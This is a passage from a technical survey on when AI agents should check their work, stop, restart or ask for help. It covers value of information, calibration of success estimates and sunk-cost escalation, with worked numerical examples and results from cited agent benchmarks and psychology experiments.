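Writing the tests first doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can misread the task in the same way when it writes the tests and the code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that revises its code and tests together. Most of its failed programs passed its own tests but failed the repository's hidden ones. This is partly expected, since the agent keeps revising until its tests pass, but it still means the tests did little to reveal the defects that remained.

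### How many checks to run

Suppose the agent can run several tests of the first kind (95% and 30%), each at a cost of 3. If the tests' errors are independent, each test the work passes makes it less likely that the next one will find a fault.

| Passes so far | Chance that the work is right | Value of perfect information | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 28.0 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 92.7% | 10.2 | 4.4 |
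| 2 | 97.6% | 3.4 | 0 |

If the first test passes, the agent should run a second and submit if that passes too. A third test is worth nothing, because a single failure would no longer change the decision. If the first test fails, the agent should rework at once, because one later pass would raise the chance of being right to only 47.5%.

The independence of the tests is the doubtful assumption here. Suppose two thirds of the wrong work that passes the first test does so because the agent misunderstood the task, and none of its tests can detect this. Each test still passes 30% of wrong work, but two tests in a row now pass 21% of it instead of 9%. After one pass, a second test is worth 0.2 instead of 4.4, so at a cost of 3 the agent should not run it. The money would be better spent on a different kind of check, such as asking the user what the task meant.

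*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the general probability that a wrong answer passes all t checks as E[Uᵗ], where U is the chance that a given wrong answer passes a single check, which can vary between answers. This probability is never lower than the average pass rate raised to the power t, which is what an agent would calculate if it treated the checks as independent. The paper also notes that an agent which requires every check to pass can stop at the first rejection, so it runs fewer checks and still accepts exactly the same answers.

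The one-stage look-ahead rule from the first section can stop too early, because it runs the next check only if that check alone is worth more than it costs. Suppose the agent is only 40% sure of its work. Reworking is best, and one test can't change that, because a pass raises the chance of being right to 67.9%, just short of the required 70%. An agent following the rule therefore runs no tests. But two independent passes would raise the chance to 87%. Testing once, and again after a pass, adds 14.1 before costs. The second test is needed only 56% of the time, so the plan costs 4.7 on average, for a net gain of 9.4.

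Economists call two sources of information *complements* if each is worth more when the other is available, and *substitutes* if each is worth less. In *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2007) illustrate complements with an enemy's coded messages and the key to the code, each useless alone. Their substitutes are two advisers who work from the same sources and will say the same thing, much like two tests that an agent writes from one misreading. They use the terms only for pairs that are complements in every decision problem or substitutes in every one, and many pairs are neither. The two tests above, for example, are substitutes for an agent that is 80% sure and complements for one that is 40% sure.

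### How well terminal agents check themselves

*Terminal agents* are language models that work by typing commands into a computer's command line. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied how ten of them checked their work on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1, with three runs per task. To find out whether the work was right when the agent began to check it, they located the first moment in each run when a complete solution existed, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and graded it with the benchmark's official tests.

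A check counted only if the agent obtained outside evidence about at least one requirement of the task, for example by running a test, compiling the program or inspecting a file it had produced. A statement that the work looked correct didn't count. Three language models labelled the runs by majority vote. On 20 runs whose labels people had corrected, the models got all the labels right 77% to 87% of the time.

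The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although their instructions didn't tell them to. The checks exposed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions detected | Right, given a passed check | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
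|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

A pass raised the chance that a solution was right from 32% to 52%, but the second figure depends heavily on how often the first solutions were right. With the same detection rates, a pass would raise the 80% in the worked example to about 90%, and the check would be worth about 12.5. The stronger agents' checks detected a smaller share of errors, probably because their remaining mistakes were harder to see, but their passes were still more reliable.

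With the payoffs of the worked example, an agent should submit only if its solution is more than 70% likely to be correct, and no agent's first pass was that reliable on average. The study may make passes look less reliable than they are, because it counts even a narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, as a pass. Its labels also cover only the first round of checks on the first complete solution, so they don't measure the reliability of the last pass before submission.

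Detecting an error is useful only if the agent can do something about it. The example's value of 40 for reworking corresponds to a 70% chance of getting the work right the second time. At 50%, reworking is worth 0 and the value of the original test falls from 17.2 to 10. At Qwen3.5-9B's repair rate of 24%, the test's value falls to 0.5. This fits the study's finding that agents with higher repair rates had much higher final success rates (a correlation of 0.98 across the ten agents), though general ability would raise both.

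Luo and colleagues then tried to train small models to check their work better. A small model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, then a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to check and repair it. They kept the successful runs and trained the small model only on the part GLM-5.2 wrote. For comparison, they trained the same models on complete runs by GLM-5.2.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on complete runs | Trained on checks and repairs of its own work |
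|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Training on complete runs also lowered success on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by 6 to 26 points, while the new method changed it by −2 to +4. Checking accounts for only part of the improvement, because the first solutions also got better, by an average of 5.5 points. The net gain after the first solution rose by an average of 7.2 points, but that figure combines better detection with better repair, so the experiment doesn't establish that a pass became more trustworthy.

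Agents check much less while the work is under way. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), seven models worked on Terminal-Bench. After an editing turn, they ran a recognized check in a later turn before the next edit only 6% to 14% of the time. When the system reminded them after an edit, they ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. Whether they should check more often depends on what the extra checks would find.

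### Choosing among checks of different price

A better check is worth using only if the value of catching more errors exceeds its extra cost. In the example, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% without more false alarms is worth 5.6, so the agent should accept up to 5.6 in extra cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of this form for a chain of agents in which a check can catch errors inherited from earlier steps but not those made at the present step. If most errors are made at the present step, even a check that catches every inherited error adds little.

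Expensive checks are worth running mainly where errors are common. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared ways of detecting false citations and found that checks by language models cost about a hundred times as much as rule-based tools. The language-model checks also raised false alarms, which outweigh the real detections when few citations are wrong. The paper concludes that these checks are worth using in a narrow range of cases, such as a queue of suspicious papers or a process in which people review every alarm.

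The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that checked its choice of action only in the final phase of a run checked 4% of steps and solved 76.6% of tasks, at 1.29 times the original cost. When it checked every fifth step, it checked 21% of steps but solved only 75.0% of tasks. Using a small model with 4 billion parameters as the checker worked nearly as well, with 76.0% solved at 1.28 times the original cost. Chance may explain some of these small differences.

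Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard, a program that chooses among checks. It intercepts an agent's action before it takes effect and lists the remembered facts on which the action depends. It estimates the probability that each fact is out of date, then runs the check with the highest net value. After each result it recalculates. If no single check is worth running, it looks for a pair that is, which deals with the problem of the agent that was 40% sure. When no check or pair is worth running, it allows or blocks the action.

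The main test used 640 simulated cases, each repeated three times. The available checks differed in cost and reliability, and some facts could not be checked. The fixed policy in the table had the same information as AMV-Guard but did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results.

| Policy | Average cost of checks | Actions allowed | Rate of harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 100% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
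| Check everything | 1.98 | 62.7% | 28.0% | 74.6% |
| Fixed policy | 1.84 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.22 | 44.2% | 7.0% | 73.9% |

AMV-Guard spent a third less on checks than the fixed policy, with almost the same rate of harm. Its results were identical to those of a planner that considered every possible sequence of checks, so looking two checks ahead was enough in these cases.

Checking everything completed slightly more tasks but caused four times as much harm. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares such policies by adding the value of extra completed tasks to the losses avoided, then subtracting the added cost. By this measure, checking everything is better only if completing a task is worth more than about 31 times the loss from one harmful outcome.

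The researchers gave AMV-Guard the cost and reliability of every check, an advantage that an agent in ordinary use would lack. In a second environment, AppWorld, it reduced the cost of checks by 21% but completed slightly fewer tasks. Each action there had only one check available, so that test covers whether to check but not which check to use.

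## What stopping rules require of success estimates

Every rule so far depends on a *success estimate*, the agent's or a monitor's probability that the current run will succeed if it continues. The worked examples mostly assumed the estimate was right. In practice, the agent has to work it out from partial evidence, and an error can lead even an optimal rule to the wrong decision.

### Estimating the right event

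A success estimate should be the probability that the run will succeed if this agent continues in its usual way with its remaining budget. Using a similar-sounding probability instead can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose success is worth 100, asking for help is worth 60, and 20 steps remain, all of which must be right. If each step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the agent will succeed with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it should ask for help. If it used its 95% confidence in the next step as the success estimate, it would continue.

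Several earlier training methods rewarded a language model for judging whether its current step or answer was right. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) argues that this target is poorly defined in long tasks, where several actions may be reasonable at the same point. Hathidara instead trains the model to predict the final outcome.

The success estimate should also account for the remaining budget. An agent with an 80% chance of finishing within 20 more steps may have almost no chance of finishing within five. Whether a stronger agent could rescue the run affects the fallback value, but it should not affect the success estimate.

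### Calibration near the threshold

Success estimates are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the runs given an estimate of 70% succeed. Language-model agents are often overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident on average, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

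In the first section's worked example, an agent that started with a belief of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5 would quit after twelve failures instead of five, which would reduce the value of the task from 12.71 to 4.92. An agent that started at 0.3 would quit after two failures, which would reduce the value to 8.50.

An error in a success estimate does no harm if it leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose an agent should continue only when its chance of success exceeds 60%. Reporting 95% when the true chance is 80% doesn't change the decision, but reporting 65% when the true chance is 55% makes the agent continue when it shouldn't.

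Shaikh uses this to bound the expected loss that a wrong estimate can cause when a junior model chooses between handing over now and finishing alone. Let B be the true probability of success given the evidence, B̂ the junior's estimate, and L the loss from a wrong answer. Each 0.01 rise in B lowers the expected loss from finishing alone by 0.01L and leaves the expected loss from handing over unchanged. The two expected losses are equal when B is at the indifference threshold τ, so making the wrong choice adds L|B − τ| to the expected loss.

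The junior makes the wrong choice only if B and B̂ are on opposite sides of τ. In that case τ lies between them, so |B − τ| can't exceed |B − B̂|. Averaging over all runs gives

$$\text{expected loss} \le L\,E|B-\hat B|$$

For example, if L is 100 and τ is 0.75, a junior that estimates 0.80 when the truth is 0.70 loses 5 by finishing alone. The bound allows a loss of up to 10.

The bound fails if the junior uses a threshold at which it is not indifferent between finishing alone and handing over. In Shaikh's counterexample, L is 1 and the junior hands over when B̂ is below 0.5, although the correct threshold is 0.75. If B is 0.49 and B̂ is 0.51, the junior finishes alone with an expected loss of 0.51, whereas handing over would have lost 0.25. The difference of 0.26 is thirteen times the estimate's error of 0.02. The bound also leaves out the option value of waiting, because it covers only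 finishing alone and handing over.

Jain and Vedam note that a wrong choice between continuing and restarting loses the difference in value between the two actions. A monitor can therefore be right on most runs and still lose most of the available gain if its few errors occur where that difference is large.

### Resolution and the Brier score

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group similar estimates, compare each group's average estimate with its success rate, and average the differences. Estimates can have a low calibration error without being useful for decisions.

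Suppose half of all runs have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, and the agent has enough evidence to tell them apart. If it reports 50% for every run, its calibration error is zero. But if success is worth 100 and asking for help is worth 60, it will ask for help on every run and average 60. It could have averaged 75 by continuing the 90% runs and asking for help on the rest. The agent's estimates lack *resolution*, the ability to separate runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

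The *Brier score* detects this problem. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The difference Y − B̂ is the sum of Y − B and B − B̂. If we square this sum and take the average, the product of the two parts drops out, because Y equals B on average given the evidence. This leaves

$$E[(Y-\hat B)^2] = E[(Y-B)^2] + E[(B-\hat B)^2]$$

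The first term on the right is the Brier score of a perfect estimate from the same evidence, and the agent can't lower this term. Lowering its own Brier score therefore reduces the mean squared gap between estimate and truth. The average gap can't exceed the square root of the mean squared gap, so this tightens Shaikh's bound.

In the example, the constant estimate has a Brier score of 0.25 and the perfect estimate has 0.09, a difference of 0.16. The square root of that difference is the true average gap of 0.4. The bound is then 40, well above the actual loss of 15. A better Brier score lowers the worst possible loss but doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a small error near the threshold can do more harm than a large one far from it.

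Hathidara's experiments show why the distinction matters. The main one trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its chance of success at every step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The table gives the range across four versions of the training. The AUC here compares steps from successful runs with steps from failing ones.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
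| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044 to 0.054 |
| AUC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| AUC within the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| Success rate for the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56% to 66% |

Much of the fall in calibration error came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Always predicting 5.7% would have given a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.054, so the trained models' Brier scores were at best slightly better. The AUC and the success rate for confident steps are better evidence that the model learned something about individual runs.

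It mainly learned which tasks were hard. Training did not measurably improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although this comparison rests on at most 13 tasks per version. An estimate of task difficulty can help an agent decide which tasks to hand over, but it is much less useful for deciding when to restart, because a fresh attempt at a hard task faces the same difficulty. In a second environment, TextWorld, the ability to compare attempts did improve over the first three steps.

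More evidence can make an agent's success estimates worse, which should never happen with a perfect estimator. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to separate successes from failures better before starting a task than when reviewing their finished work, though the differences were not always significant.

### When failing runs look successful

Shaikh tested the effect of bad evidence in the simulation described in the section on asking for help, where 40% of tasks were beyond the junior and the senior was right 90% of the time. Shaikh made some of the junior's failing runs "confidently wrong" by giving them the same signals as successful runs. Altering 30% of the failing runs reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. The junior also asked for help less often, on 37% of tasks instead of 47%, because the altered runs looked promising.

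The altered runs made up 12% of all tasks. The senior would have solved most of them, about 11% of all tasks, so the 9.5-point drop is close to the largest possible.

Recalibrating the junior would not have helped much here, although Shaikh concludes that calibration limits performance more than the decision rule does. Of every 72 runs that look successful, 60 would succeed, so the correct estimate is about 83%. This is above the final threshold of 75%, so a perfectly calibrated junior would also finish these runs alone. It would hand them over only if more than half of the failing runs looked successful. Only 30% do, so the junior mainly needs better evidence, such as a test of its answer.

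### Predictable drift

An agent that expects to lower its estimate of its chance of success should lower it now. A correct estimate equals the probability-weighted average of the values it may take after the next step. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The belief in the first section's worked example has this property, even though it falls after every failure. The belief is 0.5 before the first step. The step fails with probability 0.9, which lowers the belief to 0.444, and succeeds with probability 0.1, which raises it to 1. The average belief after the step is 0.9 × 0.444 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.5.

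Predictable drift in success estimates makes an agent act too late or too early. Suppose success is worth 100, help is worth 50, and 16 steps remain, each of which reduces the payoff by 0.5. The agent's estimated probability of success stays at 0.6 for ten steps and then always falls to 0.45. At 0.6, finishing seems worth 52, so the agent continues. After ten steps it asks for help, having lost 5. If the later estimate is right, the agent should have used 0.45 from the start and asked immediately.

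In *Last Step Matters*, average confidence fell from 77% halfway through the runs to 65% at the end. A correct estimate can't change on average over the same set of runs, so the agents could have predicted this fall. Keeping the average constant would not have been enough to make the estimates correct, since agents that reported 77% throughout would have had an even larger error at the end.

*Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether an agent's current belief predicts which way that belief will change next. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, the agent is probably favouring evidence that fits what it already believes. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models violated the martingale property on simple synthetic problems.

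Noisy measurements can look like drift, because an accidentally high reading is usually followed by a lower one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses earlier readings to correct for this. It also uses a check from the economists Augenblick and Rabin, which compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a correct belief p, the average squared change equals the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). Both are 0.028 for the first step of the worked example. If an agent overreacts to each new result, its beliefs will move more than the fall in uncertainty justifies.

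### Comparing the estimate with the alternatives

A stopping decision depends on the difference between two estimates, so they need to be comparable. Suppose an agent estimates its own chance of success at 70% and a free helper's at 60%. If the first estimate is 30 points too high and the second is right, the agent will keep a task that the helper is more likely to solve. If both estimates were 30 points too high, the agent would still choose correctly.

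The estimates should also be for the same task and the same remaining budget. A helper's overall success rate is therefore the wrong figure, and so is the success rate of full-length attempts if a restart would have only half the steps.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared continuing with restarting on the same remaining budget. For each of 30 failed coding runs, they found the first point at which a fresh attempt appeared at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They then actually restarted each run eight times. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, against a predicted 45%. The estimated success rate for continuing was 26%.

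The shortfall of 6 points could be due to chance, but some shortfall is likely with this method because choosing the cases where restarting looks best tends to select those where its estimate is too high. An agent that chooses the best-looking of several uncertain options should likewise expect that option to do worse than estimated.

### Summaries that merge different cases

An agent rarely bases its decision on the whole history of a run. It may use a summary, a count of errors or a single success estimate. Jain and Vedam show when this loses value. Let D be the advantage of restarting over continuing given the full history, and let G be the summary. The expected loss from using only the summary is

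$$\tfrac12\Big(E|D| - E\big|E[D\mid G]\big|\Big)$$

Suppose the agent has only a summary showing no progress for ten steps. In half of these runs it is working on the wrong file, and restarting would raise its chance of success by 40 percentage points. In the other half it is waiting for a slow test, and restarting would lower its chance by 30 points. With the full history, the agent would restart only in the first case and gain 20 points on average, but with the summary it would restart every time and gain only 5. The difference of 15 points matches the formula, ½ × (35 − 5).

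If restarting had been better in both cases, merging them would have lost nothing. A summary can therefore omit most of a run as long as it keeps the details that would change the decision.

A success estimate is a summary, and it can omit information the agent needs to decide whether to restart. Two runs may both have a 30% chance of success if continued, while a fresh attempt would succeed 60% of the time on the first task and 10% on the second. The agent should restart only the first run, but it can't tell this from the 30% alone.

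Randomizing the decision doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two kinds of run look identical to the agent. In one, continuing always succeeds and restarting always fails. In the other, continuing always fails and restarting succeeds with probability p. If the agent continues with probability α, its chance of success is 1 − α below that of the better choice on the first kind and pα below it on the second. The worst-case shortfall is smallest when these are equal, and it is then p/(1 + p), or one third if p is 0.5.

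### Measuring the true chance of success

Nobody can observe a run's true chance of success directly, because each run ends only once. Shen and colleagues estimate it by having an agent continue many times from the same intermediate point in a run. To recreate that point, they rerun the recorded commands in a fresh environment and check that the outputs and files match the originals. They then give the agent its earlier conversation and the number of steps it had left, and grade the result with the benchmark's tests.

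The study used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two agents, each with a limit of 100 steps. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and the study then selected failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved two to six times.

| Agent | Failed runs studied | Continuations | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47 | 15,576 | 331 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60 | 20,720 | 345 |

For the larger agent, the biggest drop in the chance of success typically came 28% of the way through a run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first code edit. Many runs therefore went wrong while the agent was still reading and forming a diagnosis.

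Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's measured chance of success did not fall. The two newest models marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Restarting at the marked steps would have lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, whereas restarting at steps chosen using the measured chance of success would have raised it from 44% to 57%. That gain assumes that the agent never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Still, the comparison suggests that detecting a mistake is a poor substitute for estimating whether the run will fail.

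The measurements take a lot of computation but are still imprecise. Success at most points was first estimated from eight continuations, which can give a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Shen and colleagues used 32 continuations around the largest drops, but in simulations the method still identified the exact step of the largest drop only 28% of the time. It was more reliable at finding a point after which success was very unlikely.

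The selection of runs also limits the findings. The larger agent had the required mix of successes and failures on only 21 of the 150 tasks, and about a quarter of the runs that Shen and colleagues tried to reconstruct did not replay exactly. Testing a monitor's calibration would require successful runs as well as failed ones. The method needs hundreds of continuations per run, so it is useful for checking a success estimate in advance but not for producing one while an agent works.

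### Runs that end too early to judge

If an agent or monitor stops a run, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. Statisticians call such a result *censored*. Jain and Vedam stress that if a run hasn't succeeded after 30 calls, we know only that it needed more than 30, not that it would have failed. In their 60-call experiment described earlier, no attempt first succeeded after call 30, but most attempts ended early, so this is weak evidence that longer runs are useless.

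Censoring makes it hard to correct estimates that are too low, because an underconfident agent stops and never sees whether it would have succeeded. By contrast, an overconfident agent continues and fails, which gives evidence that its estimate was too high.

Suppose a monitor gives each of 200 runs a 20% chance of success and stops them all, although half would have succeeded. If its developers record these runs as failures and retrain it on them, its success estimates will fall and it will stop even more runs. They could instead use extra computation to let a random 40 of the runs finish. About 20 would succeed, and a 50% success rate with a standard error of 8 percentage points is far enough above 20% to reveal the error.

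### Overoptimistic budget forecasts

Researchers can also avoid censoring by letting every run finish before they ask for estimates. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with five language models and four kinds of task: box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban), questions that require several searches, software repair and warehouse management. They recorded 128 runs per model for each kind of task, or 64 for software repair. They then showed each model its own run up to each turn and asked how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

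An agent needs to forecast the remaining cost as well as the chance of success, because the value of continuing depends on both. If success is worth 100 and has a probability of 0.6, continuing has an expected value of 35 when the remaining steps cost 25, but −15 when they cost 75.

For all 20 combinations of model and task type, forecasts that missed were more often too low than too high. On failed runs, the models still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped at the first "impossible" answer.

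| Model | Failed runs stopped | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The last column counts answers rather than runs, so the share of successful runs that the policy stopped could be higher. Lin and colleagues report that the policy reduced overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

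The savings are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that models recognize failure mainly in the last 20% of a run, because stopping that late could save at most about a fifth of the tokens. Some models may have answered early on that a task was impossible and later reversed that answer. The policy acts on the first such answer, so it would have stopped those runs early.

Fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.5% to about 90% when it predicted whether Sokoban runs would succeed. But when nearly all runs fail, a model can be highly accurate without being able to tell which ones will succeed. Qwen3 235B solved only 7% of its Sokoban puzzles, so always answering "impossible" would have been right for 93% of its runs. Forecasting the amount of budget remained harder, and after further training by reinforcement learning, the smaller model's ranges contained the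 true figure only 47% of the time.

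## Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

An agent with accurate estimates of its chances and remaining costs can still continue too long if it also counts what it has already spent. Psychologists call this the sunk cost effect. Escalation of commitment is the broader pattern of putting more into a failing course of action than its prospects justify. It can also come from overconfidence or a reluctance to admit a mistake.

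Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, give the example of two friends with football tickets on the day of a blizzard. One won his ticket in a contest and wants to stay at home, because the storm would be more unpleasant than the game would be enjoyable. The other paid $12 for his ticket and insists on going to avoid wasting the money. But the $12 is gone whether he goes or not. If he feels the same about the game and the storm as his friend, he should stay at home too.

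### When the past should matter

Past spending often comes with something that does affect the decision. Suppose an agent has spent 60 on a task worth 100 if it succeeds, and must now quit and get nothing or pay more to finish.

| What the 60 bought | Cost of finishing | Chance of success | Value of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 30 | 0.2 | −10 |
| A half-finished program | 10 | 0.2 | +10 |
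| Tests with encouraging results | 30 | 0.5 | +20 |

If the 60 already spent produced nothing useful, the agent should quit, and continuing in order to avoid wasting the 60 is the sunk cost error. If it produced the half-finished program or the encouraging test results, the agent should continue, because the program lowers the remaining cost and the test results raise the chance of success. The agent should make the same choice if it had received the program or test results for free, so the 60 itself should not affect the decision.

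*Think or Remember* (2026) measures how much past work can lower the remaining cost for language-model agents. It compares continuations that kept the model's earlier reasoning with continuations from the same point that dropped it. When the system stored its computations on earlier text, dropping the reasoning made three of four Qwen3 models 1.7 to 1.9 times as expensive to run in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science tasks, with no clear difference in success. In a further comparison of 103 matched pairs, dropping the reasoning was cheaper if the system stored nothing and had to process all the text again. Past work therefore saves money only if the agent can reuse it cheaply.

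### Can honouring sunk costs be rational?

One defence of honouring sunk costs is based on reputation. A manager who cancels a project admits that starting it was a mistake. If the admission would lower her future pay by 15, she should finish the project in the first row of the table, since finishing loses only 10. But that drop in pay is a future loss, so it belongs in her fallback value like any other consequence of stopping. Her employer doesn't bear that loss and should still want the project cancelled.

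Others can also exploit a reputation for never abandoning a project. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get new plants under construction before opponents noticed. He expected nobody to stop the programme once the steel and concrete were in the ground.

Another defence of honouring sunk costs is that it helps people who would otherwise give up too easily. Suppose an agent gives future payoffs only half their proper weight, and must spend another 60 to finish a task that will then return V. It should continue if V is above 60, but its bias makes it quit unless V is above 120. Now suppose that quitting also feels like losing the 30 it has already spent. The agent then continues if V/2 − 60 > −30, which simplifies to V > 60, the correct threshold.

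This works only at that point in the task. Once the agent has spent another 30, it has 30 left and should continue if V is above 30. But it now continues if V/2 − 30 > −60, which is true even if V is zero. The agent needs a correction equal to half the remaining cost. That amount shrinks as the task goes on, while the feeling of waste grows. Setting a limit in advance, such as a fixed number of attempts, would avoid this problem.

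The last defence is that past investment can be evidence about a project. An agent that has forgotten why it began may reasonably take a large investment as a sign that it once had good reasons. This inference is sound if the spending reflected the agent's earlier judgement, but spending that was high by chance is not evidence about the project. An agent that kept a record of its reasons can consult them directly, and should weigh them against what has happened since.

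### Experiments with people

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play managers making an investment decision. He varied whether the student was responsible for an earlier investment and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. According to Arkes and Blumer's summary, students who felt responsible for an unsuccessful choice put more money into it than students whose choice had succeeded. The usual explanation, which Davis and Bobko (1986) describe, is that people continue in order to justify their first decision.

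Staw's design varies who made the first investment, not how much was invested, so it doesn't directly test sunk costs. A student who chose a division also probably thought better of its prospects than one who took over someone else's choice, and so might sensibly need more bad news before giving up on it.

Some later results look more like learning than blind commitment. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that students escalated at first and then de-escalated, and that they escalated less when they had other investments available. An agent following an optimal stopping rule would also quit after enough failures, and sooner when a good alternative is available. *A learning-based explanation of escalation of commitment, sunk cost, and entrapment* describes an experiment in which five groups saw different patterns of gains and losses before a long series of losses.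 Only one group kept escalating. People who have seen losses followed by gains have some reason to wait out another loss, even if the pattern has since changed.

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost effect more directly at a university theatre. When each of the first 60 buyers asked for a $15 season ticket, the seller charged full price or gave a discount of $2 or $7, in random order, and described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted how many tickets the others used.

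| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

The buyers decided to buy before they knew the price, so the three groups should have been equally keen on the plays. Those who paid full price used more tickets than the others in the first half of the season, but the differences in the second half were not significant. Arkes and Blumer conclude that sunk costs affected attendance for about six months.

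The evidence from this experiment is weaker than its reputation. The first-half differences are significant only in one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would give p-values of roughly 0.07 to 0.08. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price either. The $8 buyers also used about as many tickets as the $13 buyers, even though they had paid $5 less. Perhaps getting any discount mattered more than the amount paid, for example because a promotion made buyers think the plays were unpopular. The groups were also small, whereas Olivola (2018) used at least 150 people per condition in eight later experiments on sunk-cost scenarios.

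A questionnaire in the same paper isolates the error better. Students imagined they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, then discovered that both trips were on the same weekend. They were told that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more and couldn't return or sell either ticket. Of the 61 students, 33 still chose Michigan. The choice was hypothetical, but neither remaining cost nor information about the trips can easily explain it.

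Arkes and Blumer's best-known question is harder to interpret. An airline has spent most of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget. In another version, the airline has not started and has $1 million for the whole project, and only 10 of 60 would go ahead.

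The two versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it has to pay for an entire plane. Arkes and Blumer recognized that the second plane might seem inferior, so they raised its budget to $10 million in another version. Again, 10 of 60 participants said they would build it, but the remaining cost was now ten times that in the first version. A cleaner comparison would give both groups a plane that is 90% complete and tell one group that the airline had received it for free.

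Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success, on average, at 41% when the airline had already invested and 34% when it had not. A nearly finished plane may have better prospects, but the gap might also show that spending money makes people more optimistic. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether higher estimates caused people to continue or resulted from the decision to do so. This matters because reminding people to ignore past costs won't help much if their estimate of success is already too high.

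Arkes and Blumer also draw on prospect theory, a model of choice in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss is the square root of its dollar amount, and enduring the blizzard is as bad as losing $9, so its pain is 3. If the game's enjoyment is also 3, someone with a free ticket is indifferent about going. For the friend who paid $12, staying at home feels like −√12, or −3.46, and going feels like 3 − √21, or −1.58, so he goes. The first section's argument for ignoring sunk costs assumed that costs are additive. That assumption fails here because the storm adds less pain when he already feels the loss of the $12.

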